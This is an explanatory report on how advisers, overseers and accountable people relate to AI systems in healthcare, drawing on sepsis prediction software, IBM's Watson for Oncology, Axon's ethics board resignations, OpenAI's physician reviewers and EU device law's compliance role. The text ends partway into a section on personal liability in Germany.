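# Expert advice and accountable human authority over AI decisions

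## What do "adviser", "overseer" and "accountable person" mean?

People involved with an AI system can have very different powers over it. Doctors, engineers and other specialists help companies build a system by labelling the examples it learns from, suggesting the score at which it should raise an alarm, or commenting on a design as members of a panel. Once the system is in use, other people watch its output and can reject it. Someone may also have to explain to a court, a regulator or an employer why the organisation used it. Writers on AI often call all of these people "humans in the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that the phrase covers both an annotator who labels training data and a manager who can in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. Of the two, only the manager might have a say in a decision about a real applicant.

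### A hospital buys sepsis software

Sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Suppose a hospital buys software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis. The maker consulted a group of physicians while designing it. A ward doctor now sees the alerts, and the hospital's medical director approved the purchase. Some months later, the software misses a patient with sepsis, and on another ward it has given so many false alarms that staff have stopped reading them. Which of these people could have changed anything, and when?

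The hospital is imaginary, but its software closely resembles a sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records. According to the company, 731 hospitals were running the model's second version in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at four US health systems. Every 15 minutes it computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A threshold of 30 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. A physician advising the maker could not have chosen a single threshold that suited both health systems.

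The hospital does much of the remaining work. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, prepared the same model. Epic fixed the architecture, the list of inputs and the training settings. The hospital group's staff matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past visits. Before considering whether to use it in care, they ran it for more than five months without showing the scores to any clinician.

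Hospitals can also switch such a system off. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts from Epic's first version after nurses complained that there were too many. The decision to pause lay with the health system. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts across four health systems. Between the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. The count supports the nurses' complaint about volume, but it doesn't show whether the pause was clinically right, because the researchers did not check whether the extra alerts were accurate.

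| Person | What they can change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Advising physicians | The maker's design, if the maker accepts their advice | Before release |
| Ward doctor | The response to an alert, or to a missing alert, for one patient | During a shift |
| Medical director | Whether the hospital buys the software; its threshold and continued use, if her post includes those powers | Before purchase, and possibly at any time afterwards |

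### The roles

Two of the terms, "provider" and "deployer", describe organisations. Both come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider (in device law, the manufacturer) and the hospital is the deployer.

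The two organisations also divide the system's life into different stages. For the provider, as Baum and Laux describe it, the system is running from its first deployment until its retirement. Within that period, the hospital goes through its own cycle of setting the system up, using it and inspecting the results. A design that looks finished to the provider still leaves the hospital with decisions to make, such as which threshold to choose.

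An adviser is an expert whom an organisation consults about how to build or use a system, and whose advice it may decline. If the software company had bound itself not to release the product without a certain physician's consent, that physician would have had authority over the release rather than an advisory role, whatever her title.

An overseer is a person whom an organisation assigns to watch a system in use and to intervene when needed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the organisation has to designate overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. On that view, the ward doctor does not become an overseer merely because alerts appear on her screen. Gaube and colleagues also divide the work among at least three layers, which they call real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. In their example of hospital software that reads scans,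 a radiologist overrides a single output, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends its use and reports to the vendor. A ward doctor could do the radiologist's part for sepsis alerts but not the committee's, because one doctor sees too few patients to notice that a model has got worse across the hospital.

An accountable person is a named individual who must explain a decision or a system to someone entitled to ask, and who can face consequences for it. The medical director is the obvious candidate, but her signature does not prove that she is accountable.

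### Responsibility, accountability and liability

These three terms overlap in everyday English, and many other languages, including French, German and Japanese, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" as distinct from "responsibility". The differences between the three roles become clear as soon as something goes wrong.

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a person is morally responsible for an aspect of the world if and only if they have the power to affect it causally, know enough about the situation they are deciding in, and can choose a course of action and carry it through. They are responsible even if nobody asks them to account for it. An experiment involving a drone crash, reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), suggests that people judge their own part in similar terms. Participants without a meaningful choice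 felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment recorded what people felt, which is weaker evidence about what they were actually responsible for. The finding still matters to employers, because a person whose title comes with no real options may not see the outcome as theirs to prevent.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a professional tribunal. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars would drop the possibility of consequences and count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens keeps it because without it the actor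 is only volunteering information. The consequences need not be formal punishment. An ombudsman who cannot impose any penalty may still obtain redress, and a ruined reputation also counts.

Bovens, writing about European public institutions, specifies what does not count as accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Giving orders is a form of control, but it does not oblige anyone to justify what they did. Consultation and participation contribute to a decision before anyone makes it, and they lack justification, judgement and consequences. The advising physicians' role is excluded for this last reason. Their professional body might question them about the quality of their advice, and Bovens accepts that people can answer for their part in a decision procedure. But the hospital's patients and board cannot hold them accountable in this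 way for what the software does on the ward.

Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", which any hospital using such software would face. A missed case of sepsis may trace back to the company's engineers, the physicians who advised them, the technicians who matched the inputs to local records, the committee that chose the threshold and the doctor on duty. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, start with its head, pick any member, or judge each individual on his or her own contribution. Bovens considers the individual approach the fairest, and disciplinary tribunals use it for physicians after medical errors. It also requires the most evidence, since the forum must reconstruct who did what.

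Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm or for breaking a rule. A company or hospital can be liable without any finding about which employee was at fault. Sterz and colleagues warn against using their account of moral responsibility as a guide to legal responsibility, which varies between areas of law. The hospital in the example might owe a patient compensation while the medical director answers to the board for the purchase, even though neither could have known about the patient that night.

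### Gates, switches and limits set in advance

Baum and Laux offer a way to sort these people by what they can cause. The method is to choose a particular decision process and then ask what happens if the human does nothing.

If the system produces no output without a person's action, that person is a necessary part of the process. Baum and Laux reserve "human in the loop" for this position and compare it to a gate. A compulsory signature is a gate even when the signatory never refuses. If the system produces its output anyway, but a person can prevent, change or override it, that person is "on the loop" and works like a switch. An older scale of automation, which ranks machines by how much authority they have, places the two positions next to each other. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Although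 the levels are only one step apart on the scale, the human's causal role differs in kind, because an absent human stops the process at level five and has no effect on it at level six.

People in the corrective position differ in when they act. Some watch in real time and can stop an output before it takes effect. Others review logs, for instance every week, and can change only the system's later behaviour. Others set limits in advance on what the system may do and then let it run. Baum and Laux treat setting limits as a different kind of control because the person judges the range of permitted decisions and never sees the individual case. In their example, a self-driving car brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, but its owner can adjust how sensitive the brakes are.

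The ward doctor occupies two of these positions at once. Treatment has to pass through her, because no antibiotic reaches the patient until a doctor orders it. The alerts appear without her involvement, and she can only disregard them. In the most dangerous case, the system misses the sepsis and no alert appears, so she can protect the patient only by noticing it herself. The medical director was a gate for the purchase, but signing for it gives her no role in the alerts that follow. She gains one if she can read a monthly report and raise the threshold or suspend the system.

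Baum and Laux acknowledge that the result depends on where you draw the boundaries of the process, so organisations have some choice in how they describe a system. A software company can describe its product as part of a treatment decision that a doctor always makes, while a critic can describe it as an automatic process that decides which patients the doctor looks at first. Both descriptions are accurate, but they give the doctor different roles.

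Setting limits in advance resembles design, since every design choice also restricts what a system will later do. It differs from design in that the person sets the limits while the system is already in service, sets them for one particular setting, such as a single hospital, and can inspect how the system behaves and revise them. Baum and Laux regard the possibility of revision as the most important of these three features. They classify a choice that cannot be revisited during the system's life as design rather than correction.

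Most consultation fails this test. Suppose the advising physicians persuaded the company to include nursing assessments among the inputs, but the company then fixed the list and gave them no further access to the product. Their advice may have helped patients more than any later intervention, but they were helping to design the system, not correcting it. If they also recommended a threshold that the hospital can change, the hospital has the power of correction and the physicians still have none. A standing panel would pass the test if it received performance data every quarter and the hospital had to apply the limits it set. Calling that panel "advisory" would be a mistake, because it would be correcting the system. If the hospital may ignore its conclusions, the panel is only giving advice, however often it meets.

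Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations consciously and to intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. A causal position alone is therefore not enough, and a person who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is not an overseer. Long use of a system can also weaken a competent overseer's judgement. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for years, which has reshaped her sense of which patients are in danger. She can still override the system, but she relies on judgement that it helped to form. One remedy they propose is a second overseer at another level of the organisation, structurally independent of the ward.

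### Four conditions of effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues describe what an overseer needs beyond the right position. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask when a human can reliably do that. They give four conditions. The person must have causal power, meaning that some action of theirs would avert the risk; epistemic access, meaning that they know the risk exists and which action would help; self-control, meaning that they can carry out that action; and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to. The first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so on this account an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

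Causal power does not include what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. For a system that only makes recommendations, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and report problems to the provider, as the ward doctor can. The medical director has more causal power if she can suspend the alerts, as the University of Michigan did, but much less if a committee that meets twice a year must approve the suspension. The advisers' causal power ended when the company finalised the design.

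Each of the three has only part of the relevant knowledge. The advisers understand the design but have never seen this hospital's patients. The ward doctor can examine the patient but may not know what the score means. Dutta and colleagues point out that at Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not correspond to a 60% risk of sepsis. The model also cannot predict accurately in the first hour of care for a patient who has no blood count yet. In the study by Wong and colleagues, 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan met the criteria for sepsis within that first hour. A doctor who does not know about this limitation could take the absence of an alert as reassurance. The director can learn how the system performs overall, but only if somebody measures it and tells her.

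Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that the person can choose any of the available actions and follow through. A severely sleep-deprived person may lack it, and so may anyone whose task is so dull that their mind wanders. This condition is hardest for the ward doctor to meet. At the four health systems, staff would have had to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis arising in the next 12 hours. The director works at a slower pace and can usually wait until she has rested and read the figures. The advisers may have full self-control, but they no longer have an action to choose.

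Fitting intentions are the hardest to check from outside. Sterz and colleagues discuss a manager who must both recruit the best candidates and guard against unfair recruitment, duties that may conflict. The ward doctor wants her patient to recover, but she also has other patients to see. The director may be reluctant to suspend a system whose purchase she approved. The advisers may sincerely want the product to be safe, but that does not help a patient they cannot reach.

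Sterz and colleagues support the four conditions with argument rather than measurement, and they do not specify how much of each is enough in a given setting. They allow each condition to be met to a greater or lesser degree, so a hospital could compare two arrangements without declaring either perfect.

### Five tests

Together, these accounts give five questions to ask about any arrangement in which a human is supposed to be in charge of an AI system.

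1. Is the person named? Gaube and colleagues found a risk of diffused responsibility in a hiring example with two formally designated overseers. "The clinical team" is not a name, and leaves a forum with the problem of many hands.

2. Can they override? Override authority is the power to disregard, change or reverse an output, or to stop the system, without first getting someone else's consent. The answer may differ for one alert and for the whole system, so it has to specify which.

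3. Can they see the inputs? The overseer needs access to the data that the system used in a case and to the reasons for its output. Sterz and colleagues observe that the list of overseers' abilities in Article 14 of the AI Act covers the interpretation of outputs and does not mention inputs at all.

4. Do they have time and competence? Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave subject experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Under such pressure people may fall back on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should raise doubt.

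5. Do they face consequences? There has to be a forum that can question the person and act on the answers. The form of the consequences matters as well. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make overseers more attentive, but they also note that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. A hospital that asks its doctors to justify each rejected alert, and never asks about the alerts they accepted, gives them a reason to agree with the software.

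## What can experts consulted during development change, and what can they not stop?

The physicians who advised the maker of the sepsis software have no say once the hospital is using it, but the software applies their judgement to every patient it scores. They therefore influence far more patients than a ward doctor does.

### Judgements built into the product

Experts usually start with the intended use, which covers the patients, the setting and the task, and developers choose their data and tests to match. If physicians advise a company to build a sepsis model for adults on general wards, the company has no reason to collect newborns' records, so the model may fail on newborns if a hospital later uses it in a maternity unit.

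Experts also supply labels, the answers from which a model learns. Training adjusts the model to match the labels as closely as possible, so it learns to follow habits that the labellers share. Asking several experts about each case removes some mistakes. Suppose three doctors each misjudge one yes-or-no case in ten, independently. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens in 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But if all three learned the same mistaken rule at the same hospital, the majority is wrong as often as each doctor alone, and their agreement makes the labels look reliable.

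Choosing an alert threshold means judging how bad each kind of error is. If a missed case does R times as much harm as a false alarm, expected harm is lowest when the system alerts at any risk above 1/(1 + R). A physician who considers a missed sepsis case nine times as bad as a needless alert should therefore choose a threshold of 10%, and one who considers it 19 times as bad should choose 5%. The formula works only if the score is a true probability, which Epic's sepsis score is not. R also depends on the ward, because a false alarm does more harm where one nurse looks after many patients. An adviser who recommends a single threshold is therefore choosing R for every ward that uses it, including wards the adviser has never visited.

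Test cases determine which faults anyone finds before release. If a panel writes 300 cases and the system gives no dangerous answer to any of them, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be about 1% (the usual 95% upper limit after zero failures in n cases is roughly 3/n). At that rate, a million uses would produce about 10,000 dangerous answers. This calculation also assumes the cases are a random sample of real use, which isn't true of cases that experts invent.

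Of everything experts contribute during development, only their warnings reach someone who can still act on them. For example, advisers may point out that a sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour of care, and the company can include this in the instructions. The warning then helps a patient only if the doctor on duty has read and remembers it.

### What device regulators ask of experts

In October 2021 the US, UK and Canadian regulators published *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, a list of ten principles for developers of medical devices that use machine learning. The first principle concerns multidisciplinary expertise. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their rules, later adopted an international version under the same title (2025). Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025) call the two lists "practically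 identical" in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*.

Under the 2025 wording, developers should draw on expertise from several disciplines throughout the product's life, because it gives insight into the setting, "informs" the intended use and makes the device safer and more effective. They should also rely on appropriate expertise, and on broad consensus where it exists, when choosing reference standards, which are the accepted answers against which they measure a model. They should document the reasons for their choice. Other principles cover testing the software together with its users, telling users about known limitations, giving them a way to raise concerns with the manufacturer, and monitoring performance after release.

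None of this gives an expert a vote, a right to approve the final design or a power to delay release. Under this wording, a manufacturer could consult a cardiologist, record her objection, release the device anyway and still have followed the principle. The record has some value because a regulator or court could later ask why the company overruled her. But the law firm McDermott's *FDA Issues Good Machine Learning Practice Guiding Principles* notes that the 2021 principles are "not formal or binding", and IMDRF presents its version as a call to action for regulators and standards bodies. IMDRF's April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, builds on the principles throughout a product's life. Any power to refuse has to come from other rules, such as the EU requirement that manufacturers have a person responsible for regulatory compliance, or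 from the company's own arrangements.

### Watson for Oncology

In 2012 IBM agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a leading cancer hospital in New York, to train its Watson system to recommend treatments. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT republished in Scientific American, describes a later training session that STAT's reporters attended. Three oncologists and five IBM engineers worked through cases of bladder cancer. Watson showed its top recommendation in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red, so the doctors had to give each option a colour. There was little evidence on how to treat patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, and Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, pointed out that not every decision had a randomised trial to support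 it. The oncologists chose colours anyway, and a doctor using Watson elsewhere would see the colour but not the discussion behind it.

The training taught Watson which treatments the hospital's physicians preferred, not which patients had lived longest. The physicians were open about this. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called it "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience was the next best thing to randomised trials. His argument is somewhat persuasive for rare cancers, which most doctors seldom treat.

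However, this experience came from very few doctors. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports on slides that Andrew Norden, IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, presented to colleagues in mid-2017. According to the slides, one or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer. That left no majority to correct an individual's mistake. The doctors used hypothetical cases, ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted statisticians about the number of cases.

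In one example from the slides, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carried a prominent warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the case came from system testing and involved no real patient. It also defended the use of hypothetical cases, arguing that old records may reflect outdated standards of care. The documents do not mention harm to any patient.

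How much the specialists' preferences mattered depended on who was using the product. At a hospital in Denmark, local oncologists agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases, and the hospital dropped the project. At a hospital in Mongolia's capital with no cancer specialists, doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Those patients may have gained the most, because generalists would otherwise have treated them without help, but their doctors were also the least able to notice a bad recommendation.

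Later research found more agreement than the Danish hospital had. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea, with 2,463 patients. The local cancer team's choice matched a treatment that Watson rated "Recommended" in 52.7% of cases. Agreement was 81.5% when treatments rated "For consideration" were also counted, among the 1,807 patients for whom that comparison was possible. In the seven studies with complete data, 9.6% of patients received a treatment that Watson advised against. These figures don't show whether Watson or the local team was right, or whether patients did better.

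The New York specialists strongly influenced what Watson recommended but had little influence after it gave its advice. Their own hospital did not use the software for patient care, according to a news story reposted by Low (2018), so they did not see its advice in their daily work. In South Korea, the surgeon Taewoo Kang found that Watson recommended a type of drug for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, although he normally used it only after cancer had. The software supported this with a study of patients whose cancer had spread, and it could not explain the choice. Corrections were also slow. Mark Kris, the lead trainer, said that Watson "doesn't turn around on a dime" and recalled a week in which treatment guidelines changed for every patient with metastatic lung cancer.

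IBM controlled sales and marketing. Staff at a Florida hospital told patients that Watson offered a "worldwide consultation". Neither of STAT's articles describes the specialists as having the power to correct such claims or stop a sale. IBM told STAT that it had issued 11 software releases in a year and added national guidelines for several cancers.

### Axon's ethics board

Watson's trainers were helping to make a product, whereas the ethics board at Axon, the US company that makes the Taser, judged whether products were a good idea. In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small pilot of drones armed with Tasers, for use only where a police officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted eight to four to recommend against the pilot. Knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, it also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

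On 2 June, the month after shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde killed 31 people, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, linked to live-streaming cameras. Members of its AI ethics board had pleaded with the company to hold back. Four days later nine of them resigned, out of 13 according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they said they had always understood that they were "advisory only", and Axon had rejected their advice before, but this time it had also broken its commitment to consult them.

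Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, had defended the announcement. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that he believed the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. He paused the project on the day of the resignations. In a statement published in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, he attributed the pause to what the company had learned from the discussion since its announcement.

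The timing suggests that the resignations influenced Axon's decision to pause, although public criticism was already growing. Either way, Axon made that decision and could also decide to resume. The company later bought a military drone maker, as Reilly reported in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. By resigning, the nine members also lost an early view of a police technology company's plans, which they had valued.

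The board members credited their advice with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media. Axon accepted the advice in those cases, but the drone announcement showed that the board could do little when Axon did not.

### OpenAI's physicians

OpenAI consulted many more experts than IBM had. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, a section of its chatbot to which users can connect their medical records. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 260 physicians with experience in 60 countries had by then given feedback on the model's answers over 600,000 times. Their feedback influenced, for example, how urgently the model should tell people to see a clinician. By June they had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*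 (2026). OpenAI turns their comments into rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer that its researchers use to measure each model. A physician's judgement can therefore affect how OpenAI assesses models that he or she never sees.

OpenAI has some evidence that this work helped. It asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. A separate panel of physicians compared those answers with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, above those from the physicians and the older models. The comparison measured the quality of answers to selected questions, and OpenAI did not follow what happened to patients.

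The volume of messages limits how much physicians can review. OpenAI says it receives billions of health messages a week, so all the answers physicians had ever reviewed came to fewer than one for every thousand messages in a single week. It describes ChatGPT Health as not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but people can still ask it for either. In its two posts, the company describes physicians reviewing answers, defining good ones and identifying failures, but it doesn't mention any power to hold back a model.

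On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Iowa's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the suits also accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and seek court-ordered changes, civil penalties and damages. Florida had sued in June. California sued over safety claims in November, as KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports.

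These claims are all still allegations. They concern ChatGPT as a whole, not just its health section, and they do not establish that the physicians advised badly or that OpenAI ignored them. Good advice may have improved the typical answer while some answers still did harm. In its response to the October suits, OpenAI pointed out that external experts review its policies and the model's behaviour. A court might treat that as evidence of care, but it would not hold the experts to account. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants, but none of the physicians.

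### Committees that advise and boards that can refuse

Public bodies use advisers in the same way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convenes committees of outside experts on difficult drugs and devices, but its regulations leave the decision to the agency's commissioner. In November 2020 one committee considered aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. Only one of the drug's two large trials had given a positive result, and the FDA asked the committee whether that trial could reasonably serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

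The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on a different argument, that clearing amyloid plaques from the brain was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. An agency that must consult its advisers but need not follow their advice also chooses which questions to ask them. Three members resigned in protest.

By contrast, research ethics boards in the United States, called institutional review boards, can approve a study on human subjects, require changes to it or reject it. Hospital or university officials may not overrule a rejection, though they may block a study the board has approved. The board can also suspend a study if the researchers break the board's conditions or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review. A board can have these powers while belonging to the same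 university as the researchers, so a binding refusal does not require an outside regulator.

The boards' powers are narrow. Under US rules, they are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. Such a board might have rejected a trial of Taser drones as too dangerous for the participants, but it could not have done so because drones in schools would be bad for society, which was close to the Axon board's concern. Review boards also normally have no say once a product moves from research into ordinary use.

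### Why advice is still worth having

Some faults are visible only to people who look at the design. A doctor using Watson saw one recommendation at a time, and no single recommendation would have shown that it reflected the preferences of one or two people. An officer deciding whether to fire a drone's Taser would not be deciding whether schools should have such drones. Preventing such a fault before release also protects every later patient or bystander, whereas an overseer has to catch it in every case.

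Advisers can be independent in a way employees are not. Axon's board members had careers elsewhere and could resign publicly. But this independence depends on the terms of the appointment, and an adviser who relies on the company's fees or data has less freedom.

People may also speak more frankly when they do not have to answer for the result. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from an IBM executive rather than an outside adviser. In internal slides, Norden warned IBM's managers that a rigorous study of Watson could have "serious adverse business consequences". When STAT's reporters asked him about clinical trials, he dismissed the idea that IBM should have run one before selling the product. The contrast suggests that candour depends on the audience. Confidential advice also has a drawback, because the hospitals buying Watson never saw his warning.

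### What would turn advice into authority

A veto over release is the most obvious addition. With one, the Axon board's vote of eight to four would have ended the pilot. The veto has to cover new uses of a product as well as new products. Otherwise a company could avoid it by renaming the project, as Axon in effect avoided its board's advice by announcing a different use from the one the members had voted on.

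Experts who decide only once, before release, must still guess how people will use the system. Access to usage data would let them check those guesses. Watson's trainers could have seen that Danish oncologists disagreed with two-thirds of its recommendations, and asked why. OpenAI already runs automated monitors that look for possible factual errors in health answers, and it reports that the rate of flagged answers fell by 71% in two months. If physicians could inspect samples of the flagged conversations, with privacy protections, they would learn about failures that no one had thought to test for.

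The experts would also need the power to have the design changed later. When lung cancer guidelines changed within a week, someone had to be able to require an update, or to withdraw the affected recommendations until the update was ready. With that power, the experts would be correcting a system in use as well as advising on it.

Giving a board the power to block a system has drawbacks. A board that wrongly blocks a useful system harms patients, such as those in a hospital with no oncologist, and this harm is much harder to trace than an injury from a bad recommendation. Board members would have to give reasons for a refusal and might be held responsible for a product they had allowed. Some experts who now give their opinions freely would decline to serve on those terms, and a company would have a stronger motive to appoint people who rarely block products.

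## Who answers for a medical device under device law?

Device law places the main duty on a company, the manufacturer, and few duties on advisers. It also singles out a few individuals by role. EU law requires manufacturers to appoint a compliance specialist. Under US criminal law, an executive who had the power to prevent a violation can be held liable for it. In England, NHS standards require the maker of health software and the hospital that uses it to each appoint a clinician to oversee its safety.

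### The manufacturer's duty

The EU's main law on devices is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation. If the maker of the sepsis software sold it in Europe, the company would have to manage the software's risks, evaluate the clinical evidence, document the design, run a quality management system and monitor performance after sale. It would also have to correct, withdraw or recall the software if it had reason to believe the software broke the rules. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment also normally needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale.

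The company keeps these duties even if outside physicians chose the labels and the threshold. The regulation requires much less of a hospital that buys a device and uses it as intended. But anyone who alters a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. Mass General Brigham trained Epic's model on its own patients' records, but Epic had designed the product for local training. A European hospital that went further, for instance by adding inputs, might take on those duties too.

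### The person responsible for regulatory compliance

Article 15 of the regulation requires each manufacturer to have at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance" within its organisation. According to *Person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC)*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, regulators wanted an identified individual to look after the compliance of released devices and the monitoring that follows.

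A compliance person with a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science needs at least a year's experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices. Someone without a degree needs four years. Neither route requires clinical work or knowledge of machine learning, even when the device is a sepsis model.

BSI's *Have you identified your person responsible for regulatory compliance?* explains that a manufacturer with fewer than 50 staff and a small turnover may use an outsider, who must be permanently and continuously available. Larger companies often divide the work. BSI's *Responsible persons* notes that they may do so if they define each person's share in writing and leave no duty uncovered. The manufacturer must also register these people's names and contact details and keep them up to date, so an authority investigating the software would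 know whom to contact.

Article 15 makes the compliance person responsible for ensuring five things.

| Duty | What it would mean for the sepsis software |
|---|---|
| Staff check each device properly before release, under the company's quality system | Each new version has passed the tests that the company's own procedures demand |
| The technical documentation and the declaration of conformity exist and stay current | The file describes the version on sale, including its weakness in the first hour of care |
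| The company meets its monitoring duties after sale | Someone collects and analyses hospitals' data on missed cases and false alarms |
| The company reports serious incidents and safety actions to the authorities | A report goes in within 15 days of the company learning of a serious incident, or 10 if a patient died |
| For a device still under clinical investigation, the company issues a signed safety statement | The statement confirms that the software meets the safety requirements, apart from the points under study |

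The fourth duty is harder to apply to a predictive model than to a broken pump. A serious incident involves a malfunction, a decline in performance or inadequate information from the manufacturer. But a sepsis model that catches 60% of cases will miss the other 40% while working as its manufacturer described. When a patient dies after a missed alert, the compliance person has to work out whether the software failed or the miss was within its known error rate, and a single case is rarely enough to tell. The regulation also requires manufacturers to report significant increases in less serious incidents and expected side effects. This could reveal a model that is getting worse, if hospitals send the manufacturer enough data.

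### A protected role with limited power

The compliance person may have to tell managers that a profitable product is not ready. Article 15 therefore forbids the manufacturer from disadvantaging them for doing their duties properly, whether they are an employee or a contractor. BSI takes this to cover financial and professional disadvantage.

The protection is weaker than the one EU privacy law gives data protection officers, who monitor how an organisation handles personal data. The organisation may not instruct these officers on how to do their job, and they report directly to its highest level of management. Article 15 contains neither rule, so a manufacturer could place its compliance person several levels below the executive who decides the launch date.

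Article 15 also does not expressly give the person a veto over release. It makes them responsible for ensuring that a proper check takes place, and a well-run company will stop a launch if they report that the check was not properly done. Under EU medicines law, by contrast, a "qualified person" must certify that a batch of medicine meets the requirements before the manufacturer can release it. A device company that wanted its compliance person to have the same power would have to write it into its own procedures.

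The compliance person works for the manufacturer, is accountable for its compliance, and oversees the paperwork and monitoring that surround the product. The role gives them no say over decisions about a patient. They normally see a case only after the hospital has reported it, and the doctor who has to respond to an alert may not know they exist. They can't look at the chart of a patient whose score stayed low, order antibiotics or tell the ward doctor to ignore the software.

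### Personal liability in Germany

Article 15 sets no penalty for a compliance person who does the job badly. The regulation leaves penalties to the member states, so national law determines whether the individual faces punishment as well as the company. Snitem's *Person responsible for regulatory compliance* (2021), a guide from the French device industry's trade body, has a section on penalties.

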